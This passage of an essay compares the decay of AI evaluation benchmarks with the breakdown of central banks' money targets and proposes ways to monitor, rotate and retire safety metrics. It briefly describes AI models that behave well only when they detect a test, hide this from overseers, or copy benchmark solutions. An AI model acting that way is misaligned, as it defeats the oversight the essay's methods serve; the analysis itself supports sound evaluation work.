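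AI evaluators have admitted decay much faster than central banks did, within months or at once, partly because their tests are used for shorter periods. SWE-bench Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI dropped it, so the six months in which scores stalled made up a third of that time. Canada's target went unused for a year, which was about a seventh of the time it was in place. Dropping an AI test is also less disruptive. Nobody had set wages or priced government bonds by SWE-bench, and no finance minister had tied their reputation to it.

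### Replacements that fail like the original

Thomas Hoenig, a Federal Reserve official, later recalled that redefining M1 several times didn't repair it, and that its replacement, M2, lasted only a few more years. Switching to a closely related indicator usually fixes only the fault that people have just noticed, though it is tempting because most of the old data and methods still apply. The shifts that had disrupted M1 didn't affect M2, but mutual funds did. Friedman and Kuttner similarly complained that lawmakers who write rules for central banks tend to address the previous problem.

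SWE-bench Pro failed after less than five months. OpenAI had chosen it because it showed fewer signs of contamination, but hadn't yet checked its tasks as thoroughly as those in SWE-bench Verified. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter then flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken, while experienced software engineers found 249 broken. Many had the same faults as tasks in SWE-bench Verified, such as checks that required details missing from the description. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

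The best score, 80.3%, was too high for a test with so many broken tasks. It means the model passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken ones. About 69 of the broken tasks were faulty mainly because their checks were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. Some may have been good guesses, since a broken task isn't always impossible. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Because these flaws can raise or lower the score, a developer can't treat it as either a minimum or a maximum for what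 a model can do.

The Bank of Canada avoided this mistake by testing M1A as a possible target and rejecting it. It then had no target for eight years, a period that Monetary Frameworks, a website on countries' monetary policies, classifies as "loosely structured discretion".

A monetary aggregate can also become useful again. By 1998 Ragan and Trehan saw signs that M2 had returned to a more normal relationship with the economy. A saturated test won't become useful again for the most capable models, because they are unlikely to get worse at it. The test may still help in judging smaller and cheaper models.

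### When the overseer breaks the link

Changed conditions, changed measurement and adaptation by the people being steered explain most of the table, but not cases where the overseer distorts its own indicator. Manheim and Garrabrant's "causal" kind of Goodhart effect, one of four they distinguish, covers these cases. An overseer acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and so breaks its link with the goal. In their simplest example, a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. British overfunding was close to this, since it lowered £M3 without restraining bank lending much. A developer does the same when it trains a model on its own safety test without making the model safer in general.

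Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure "adversarial" when someone with different aims breaks the link between a measure and its goal. This describes the banks that got around the corset. They note that the teacher's case would also be adversarial if the teacher were the one being assessed. An AI developer often assesses itself. It can fix the causal problem by keeping its tests out of training, but only an outside evaluator can remove its temptation to choose tests on which its models do well.

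Their "extremal" kind describes METR's difficulty better than saturation alone. A link that holds in the usual range may fail at extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. That left METR with little data for judging the strongest models.

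The fourth kind is the regressional effect, in which the measure with the best record is chosen partly because it was lucky. None of the four fits the American breakdown of 1974 very well, since nobody was trying hard to move M1. "Changed conditions" is a vaguer but more accurate description of that breakdown.

### Where AI differs from money

A central bank learns every month from new inflation figures how well it is meeting its final goal, though the figures reflect decisions made a year or two earlier. The worst AI harms may never have happened, so evaluators can't check whether test scores predict them. Waiting doesn't help much. Suppose the chance of a disaster is either 1% or 5% a year. The chance of ten years without one is about 90% at the lower risk and 60% at the higher. Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely would be only 60% confident in the lower one after ten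 years without a disaster.

Evaluators also have fewer cases to learn from. Goldfeld had 88 quarters of data on a single economy. Fithian's study of time horizons used results on 228 tasks, but from only 26 AI systems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up, and named the shortage of tests that cover enough models as the main limit on its analysis. This difference matters less than it might seem, because economists with two decades of data still didn't foresee that their equation was about to fail.

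A more serious difference is that an AI model may deceive its overseers. The depositors who left M1 had no interest in misleading the Bank of Canada. Even the British banks that got around the corset did so using bills that the Bank of England could count. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may show no sign of this in its actions, and testers can't yet read its reasoning or internal activity reliably enough to be sure whether it is happening.

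Central banks also chose their own indicators, and the British government kept £M3 partly to protect its reputation, but neither had a product to sell. An AI developer often selects the test, runs it, interprets the result and then profits from the release. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The audit's findings are believable, despite timing that could look convenient, because an outside critic had reached a similar conclusion months earlier. Without outside checks, it would be hard to tell whether a company dropped a test because it was flawed or because the results were unfavorable.

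Evaluators can repeat an experiment with one thing changed, whereas central bankers cannot rerun 1979 with a different money target. Friedman and Kuttner had to make six assumptions about how the economy works to separate money-demand shocks from the other shocks in their data. An evaluator can take a stored model, change one line of the prompt and compare the results, as peralice did with Fable 5.2. When METR changed its tasks, it could run older models on the new ones. Evaluators can do this only while the old model is available, and the results show how the model behaves in the test, not in use.

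Evaluators can also keep their questions secret, whereas a central bank has to publish its target if it wants the target to influence wages and prices. But secrecy doesn't help when conditions change. Britain didn't publish its 1972 target for M3, and M3's link with spending still broke down. Secret questions may also leak if testers have to send them to a model on the developer's computers.

### Target the outcome, or study the decay

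Davies, the blogger who used the thermostat to criticise Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, thinks an overseer should target what it cares about, as central banks did when they adopted inflation targets. *goodhart as epistemologist* applies the same argument to schools, where people who complain about "teaching to the test" are really objecting that the test doesn't measure what they want children to learn. A later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, adds that an overseer should specify the result it wants and the resources available, and leave the method to the people doing the work. An overseer that needs proxies to watch those people probably doesn't trust them.

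Reinhart and Reinhart (2018) use inflation targets as further examples of Goodhart's law, because central banks were struggling to raise inflation to its target. This isn't a strong objection to Davies, because inflation was still a good measure of whether the banks had reached their goal. A reader of the later post raises a better objection, which is that officials can count only detected smallpox cases, so they can lower the figure by testing less. The same reader points out that letting a central bank compile the inflation figures would be a mistake.

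Davies's approach works only if the harm is common enough to count, someone other than the developer counts it, and society can survive the cases that reveal a failure. AI-assisted fraud could meet these conditions, but an AI-assisted biological attack doesn't, because an overseer can't wait for several attacks to find out whether its safeguards work. Davies accepts that most managers have to use some proxies. They should use several overlapping measures, replace them regularly, and investigate a bad reading rather than let it automatically trigger serious consequences.

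In an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco assume the opposite, that every AI metric will decay under enough pressure. They argue that replacing each failed test with a better one isn't enough. Overseers should also ask why the old test once seemed adequate, and some institution should have the main job of checking the tests. They would also give each major test an expiry date.

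Their comparison is the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror that was the wrong shape by about two microns. The instruments that tested the mirror were faulty, but the error was consistent, so engineers could work out what had gone wrong and correct for it. Their plan also needs a sign that the test is wrong. Astronomers knew about Hubble's fault within weeks because the pictures were blurred, but an AI test that misses a rare danger may give no such sign until the danger occurs.

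The plan also works only if the lessons of one failure apply to the next. Goldfeld studied the failure of the M1 equation carefully, but his best repair still forecast poorly in other periods. After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a test with many of the same faults, but the lesson still helped, because a similar audit found those faults within five months.

Gasser and colleagues are probably wrong that decay is always inevitable, since German money demand stayed fairly steady for two decades. Their advice doesn't depend on that claim, because overseers have reason to check any test that might decay. They want regular reviews of whether tests still track the risks they are meant to measure, which requires a record of what happens after release. They cite a March 2026 report in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that such monitoring was still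 underdeveloped. Davies's approach needs the same record, which would let overseers judge developers by results for common harms. For the rarest and worst harms, the record could include only near misses and smaller incidents, so overseers would still have to rely on tests they can't fully check.

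## How to monitor, rotate and retire a safety metric

An overseer can't tell that a test has stopped working unless someone wrote down beforehand what the test should predict. Goldfeld could measure the breakdown of M1 because the money-demand equation gave a prediction for every quarter. Most AI safety tests come with no such prediction. A developer reports that a model misbehaved in 2% of scenarios but doesn't say how many incidents to expect once the model is in use, so nothing that happens later can show that the 2% was misleading.

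### Adding up the errors

A better report would include a forecast. For example, the developer might predict that a model with a score of 2% will cause about four incidents per million tasks in its first month, and add that such forecasts are usually off by about one incident per million. The developer then has to keep the forecasting formula unchanged, because a revised one can hide the errors, as the Federal Reserve's altered money-demand equation did in 1974. Trying a new formula does no harm as long as somebody keeps checking the old one's forecasts against actual incidents.

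It is also tempting to wait. Money demand had seemed to shift several times before 1974, Goldfeld recalls, and the puzzles had mostly cleared up once statisticians revised the data. An overseer with that experience needs a rule, agreed in advance, for when a run of errors has gone on too long to be bad luck. Factories use one called the cumulative sum:

S = max(0, previous S + *e* − *k*)

Here *e* is the latest error divided by its usual size, and is positive when the error is in the direction that worries the overseer. The allowance *k* stops small errors from building up. S never goes below zero, so a long good record can't cancel out later misses. The alarm goes off when S exceeds the limit *h*. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, sets *k* at half the size of the shift the user wants to catch quickly. It uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 to look for a shift of one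 usual error.

The table applies these values to the static errors in Goldfeld's M1 forecasts, taking $1.5 billion as the usual size of an error.

| Quarter | Static error, billions of 1972 dollars | *e* | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 Q1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1974 Q2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1974 Q3 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1974 Q4 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 1975 Q1 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 8.6 |

The alarm comes in the first quarter of 1975, just as Congress was asking the Federal Reserve for money targets.

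The $1.5 billion comes from a related equation and is Goldfeld's typical error for demand deposits alone from 1952 to 1973. He measured it in a dynamic simulation, where errors accumulate, so the right figure for static M1 errors may well be smaller. The choice has little effect on the date, since the alarm comes one quarter earlier with $1 billion and in the same quarter with $2 billion. The data are a bigger problem, because statisticians had revised them by the time Goldfeld wrote in 1976, and someone making this calculation in early 1975 would have had different numbers.

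The rule also wouldn't have caught the problem sooner than people did. The Federal Reserve's staff already thought the errors were unusual in late 1974, and a cruder rule that reacts to any single error more than three times the usual size would have gone off in the same quarter as the cumulative sum. But a published rule would have made the staff's doubts harder to keep private, because somebody would have had to tell Congress that the equation behind the new targets had just failed its check.

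### An invented AI example

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a sandbox test measures how often a model uses something it shouldn't. With past models, each percentage point on the test corresponded to about two incidents per million real tasks, and forecasts based on that ratio were usually off by one incident per million. The developer now releases five models, two months apart.

| Release | Test score | Forecast incidents per million tasks | Actual incidents | *e* | S |
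|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 4 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 3 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 6.2 |

The problem isn't obvious because both measures improve with every model, but the test score has fallen by two-thirds and the incident rate by only a quarter. The alarm goes off at the fifth release, about nine months after the first if it takes a month to count the incidents. It doesn't distinguish between models learning to recognise the test and users giving them riskier work.

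The developer also needs a lot of data. If incidents occur about five times per million tasks, checking five million tasks for each model still leaves an error of about one incident per million due to chance.

Even with good counts, a developer can score only one new forecast per release. The next table uses the textbook's average delays for a version of the rule that detects errors in both directions.

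| Size of the lasting error, compared with the usual error | Forecasts before the alarm | Delay with quarterly data | Delay with a release every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 38 | 9.5 years | 6.3 years |
| Equal | 10.4 | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Double | 4.0 | 1 year | 8 months |

SWE-bench Pro lasted less than five months as OpenAI's recommended coding test, which is two or three releases at this pace. So the rule can catch a safety test that decays slowly, but finding one that fails quickly requires auditing its questions.

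The developer can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. With these settings, a false alarm comes once in 465 forecasts on average. That is about every eight hours for a factory that takes a measurement every minute, but every 77 years for a developer with a release every two months, who needs far less caution. If the developer lowers *h* to 2 and watches only for too many incidents, the average delay for an error of the usual size is about nine months, by a standard approximation, with one false alarm every six or seven years. In the invented example, the alarm would come at the third release. The developer can also start S at half of *h* instead of zero. With *h* = 5, this cuts the average delay from 10.4 forecasts to 6.35 and barely increases the false alarms, according to the textbook chapter. This head start makes sense just after a change of test, when the overseer has least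 reason to trust the link.

Splitting the data by customer or product gives more forecasts to score, but fewer of them are independent than it seems. If a model has learned to recognise the test, the forecasts for all its customers will be wrong at the same time.

### Counting what happens after release

All this requires consistent counts of incidents, and hardly anyone keeps them at present. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists obstacles to monitoring drawn from three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants wanted agreed baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Reliable judgements of whether an output was correct are often late, expensive or unavailable. Each public database of AI incidents defines an incident differently, and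 participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers. Companies have little incentive to report incidents. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, and one asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance.

The NIST report lists problems but sets no rules for how often to re-evaluate a system, what should trigger a new evaluation or when to stop. A cumulative sum would provide a trigger for tests that come with a forecast, but only if the developer freezes the counting method along with the formula. If the developer doubles the number of conversations it reviews, it will find more incidents, and S will rise even though nothing is wrong with the test. Reviewing a random sample of fixed size avoids this. Rao and colleagues also point out that nobody may be able to monitor how people use an open-weight model, which anyone can download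 and run. For those models, a developer may never get an incident rate to compare with the forecast.

### Renewing the questions

Overseers shouldn't wait for an alarm before they write new questions. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 tests of language models and found 29 of them highly saturated. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

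saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

A saturation near 1 means the test can't separate the top five models. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 88%. The usual standard error of the gap is about 2.1 points, which gives a saturation of 0.03. But the study replaces the number of questions with its square root, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. Treating 400 questions as 20 raises the standard error to 9.5 points and the saturation to 0.84, which counts as high.

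The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on one choice. When the researchers used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking of the tests hardly changed, so it is the better evidence. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Older tests were somewhat more saturated than newer ones, but that difference on its own could be chance.

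Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 tests were private. The result is still plausible, because even when secrecy stops models from memorising the answers, newer models can score higher by being more capable.

A private reserve of questions is still useful for measuring contamination. The tester writes one pool of questions, publishes a random half and keeps the rest private. If leaked answers lift a model's public score from 60% to 68%, its score on the reserve stays near 60%. With 500 questions in each half, chance typically produces a gap of about three points, so an eight-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With 100 in each half, chance typically produces a gap of nearly seven points, so the tester can conclude very little.

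Each use of the hidden reserve questions exposes them a little, because they usually have to pass through the developer's computers. Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating hidden questions. A tester could replace a quarter of them every three months, so that no question stays in use for more than a year.

Secret tests make it harder for outsiders to hold the tester to account. The forum commenter who found unsolvable tasks in SWE-bench Pro could check them because they were public. If the tasks had been private, the faults might have lasted much longer. Testers can recover some of this scrutiny by paying independent reviewers to check the private questions before use, and by publishing each batch when they retire it. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of the batch at the start, a short code that would no longer match if someone later changed a question. Outsiders would then find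 out within about a year whether a test had been fair. That would be too late for the release the test influenced, but it gives the tester a reason to be careful.

### Putting old and new tests on one scale

If a model scores 80% on last year's questions and its successor scores 60% on this year's, the new model may be worse or the new questions may be harder. The usual complaint about rotation is that it makes scores impossible to compare over time, but testers can solve much of this problem by running the same models on both sets of questions.

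Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this on a large scale, with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose *a* is 2, the old test has difficulty 1 and the new one has difficulty 2. A model with capability 2 scores 88% on the old test and 50% on the new one. A model with capability 3 scores 98% and 88%. A tester who ran only the weaker model on the old test and only the stronger one on the new test would see 88% twice and conclude that nothing had changed.

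Only the difference between *C* and *D* affects the score, so someone has to choose a zero point. The researchers set it at the difficulty of one old test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI's public index uses the same method but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Faults in the underlying tests carry over to the scale, and one number can't describe a model fully. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that involves images. This is a bigger problem for safety metrics, because a model can become more capable and behave worse at the same time. Testers should link only tests that measure the same kind of conduct.

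Ho and colleagues also tested whether the scale could detect a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They suggest using it to prompt a closer look. With that many false alarms, it would be a poor trigger for automatic action.

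Reliably linking an old scale to a new one also takes more shared models, meaning models scored on both, than testers usually have. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared METR's old and new time horizons for seven shared models. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so no single conversion factor can link the two. Testers would need 23 to 31 shared models to reliably detect a 10% stretch or squeeze of the scale, or fewer if they chose models that cover the whole range of scores. Costa recommends keeping a fixed panel of models that includes open-weight ones. Developers can withdraw closed models, but a tester who has downloaded an open-weight model can rerun it years later.

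Testers can also carry some questions over from one version to the next. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a fixed set of anchor questions, each of which at least one model on a panel gets right between 20% and 80% of the time. The anchors define the scale on which testers place new questions. They work poorly for a model well outside the panel's range, so the method generates new questions near that model's limit. The link between versions is therefore weakest for the strongest new models, the ones safety decisions are usually about. Rotation makes scores somewhat less comparable, but so does keeping a test unchanged once every new model scores close to 100%.

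### Thresholds that move after each miss

A developer that compares each model only with the last one can also miss a large cumulative increase in risk, as happened with the Federal Reserve's base drift. Suppose it allows a release if the new model's misuse rate is no more than 20% higher than its predecessor's. If five models in a row each raised the rate by 20%, all five would pass, but the fifth model's rate would be about 2.5 times that of the model before the first increase (1.2⁵ = 2.49).

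The developer should hold every model to the same fixed limit, and move that limit only when results from the shared panel of models show that the test has changed. If the panel's average misuse rate is 2% on the old scenarios and 3% on the new ones, the developer can reasonably raise a 1% limit to 1.5%. The developer should not move the limit because a new model scores 1.4% on the old scenarios.

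### Writing the retirement conditions first

In his early 1976 warning, Bouey named the right causes of failure but gave no figure that would have obliged the Bank of Canada to act. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) propose that the makers of an AI test write a retirement plan when they create it. The paper lists seven grounds for retirement, including saturation, contamination, wrong answers and assumptions that no longer hold. It sets no numerical limits and compares its criteria to case law, which builds up from one decision to the next.

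That flexibility suits a research test, but when a safeguard depends on the result, it gives too much discretion to people who want the test dropped. The plan for a safety metric could say, for example, that the overseer will stop relying on the test if S exceeds 5, if independent reviewers find more than 10% of the tasks broken, or if a cue that the model is being tested cuts the misuse rate by more than half. The exact numbers matter less than setting them before anyone knows which models they will affect.

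Sometimes only part of a test has failed. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a study that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test, but in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. A company that wants a general score could drop the virology questions and keep the rest. Someone who uses the test to judge biological risk would lose the part they need most, and they could not have spotted the problem from the overall error rate.

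When a condition is met, the overseer can demote the test to an information variable before removing it. Testers keep running the test and publishing its scores, but the scores no longer decide anything. Even a saturated test can be informative. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) looks at a safety test on which 67 of 77 AI models scored above 95%. A statistical model of the answers to individual questions, which accounts for how well each question separates safer models from less safe ones, still spread those 67 over a wide range. Because these AI models fail so few questions, a low position in that range is a reason to look more closely at a model but not enough to block its release.

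Retiring a test can remove the safeguard that depended on it without anyone noticing. If developers were using the test to rule out a dangerous ability, they should assume that new models have the ability until another test rules it out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

An overseer that retires a metric should also tell the public why. San Joaquin and colleagues propose a report that gives the affected version, the evidence, any replacement and advice on how to read past results. Without such a report, people may keep trusting the metric, as some Canadians trusted the M1 range after their central bank had stopped following it.

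### Who decides

If tests become easy to retire, companies may retire the ones that make their models look dangerous. San Joaquin and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that companies will keep using outdated tests that make their models look good. Both are likely, because a company benefits from keeping favorable tests and dropping unfavorable ones, so the decision should belong to someone who doesn't benefit either way. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest a board of independent experts, with a way to appeal, and would let governments or industry bodies retire a test whose makers have abandoned it.

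Such a board would be slow, and many of the people who know enough to sit on it have worked for the developers. But a company could retire a test without the board's consent unless doing so would loosen its safeguards. The company should also have to run its current model on both the old test and the replacement, and publish the results before it switches. If the model fails the old test and passes the new one, anyone can ask why. The company may have a good answer, because the old test may be broken. It may also have mixed motives, as Volcker did when he suspended M1. Publishing both results wouldn't reveal the company's motives, but it would let outsiders examine the technical case.

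### Expiry dates

The essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposes a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, so that a test becomes invalid after a set date unless someone shows that it still works. Without such a clause, a test normally stays in use until someone makes the effort to remove it. The essay also lists warning signs for reviewers, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, or scores that improve while results in real use don't.

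The weakness of expiry dates is that they are unrelated to when a test fails. An annual expiry would have come too late for SWE-bench Pro. The American law requiring the Federal Reserve to set ranges for money growth lapsed only in 2000, seven years after Greenspan told Congress that M2 was no longer reliable. A good test could also lapse because nobody paid for the review. Expiry dates work best as a backup to retirement conditions, and any safeguard tied to a test should stay in force when the test expires.

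The essay cites as a precedent the US Food and Drug Administration's change control plans for medical devices that use AI. Each plan sets out in advance how a device will change and how its maker will check each change. This shows that a regulator can approve a process for making changes before anyone knows their details. But the plans mainly cover changes to the product, and a developer allowed to revise its own tests in the same way would need closer supervision.

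### Changing a threshold set in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold will need repeated revision, and the European Commission can change it, and add other indicators, as technology develops. The Commission doesn't need a new law to do so, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change. That is an improvement on the American requirement for money-growth ranges, which only Congress could change.

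Training compute is an indicator of what a model can do, but the relationship between the two changes quickly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. At the sixfold rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 2.8 × 10²³ two years later, well below the threshold.

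The power to amend the threshold is useful only once the Commission has decided which models the threshold should catch. To catch every model above some level of danger, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and it will cover more and more small developers. Leading developers have been using more compute, so the threshold has to rise if it should catch only the leading models of the day.

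Outsiders can't easily check the choice. In Costa's sample of 62 models, 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those released in 2026, had no public estimate of training compute. Only seven models in the sample had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. The Commission can demand the compute figures from developers. If it published them with each review, even in broad bands, outsiders could test whether compute still predicts what the law assumes it predicts.
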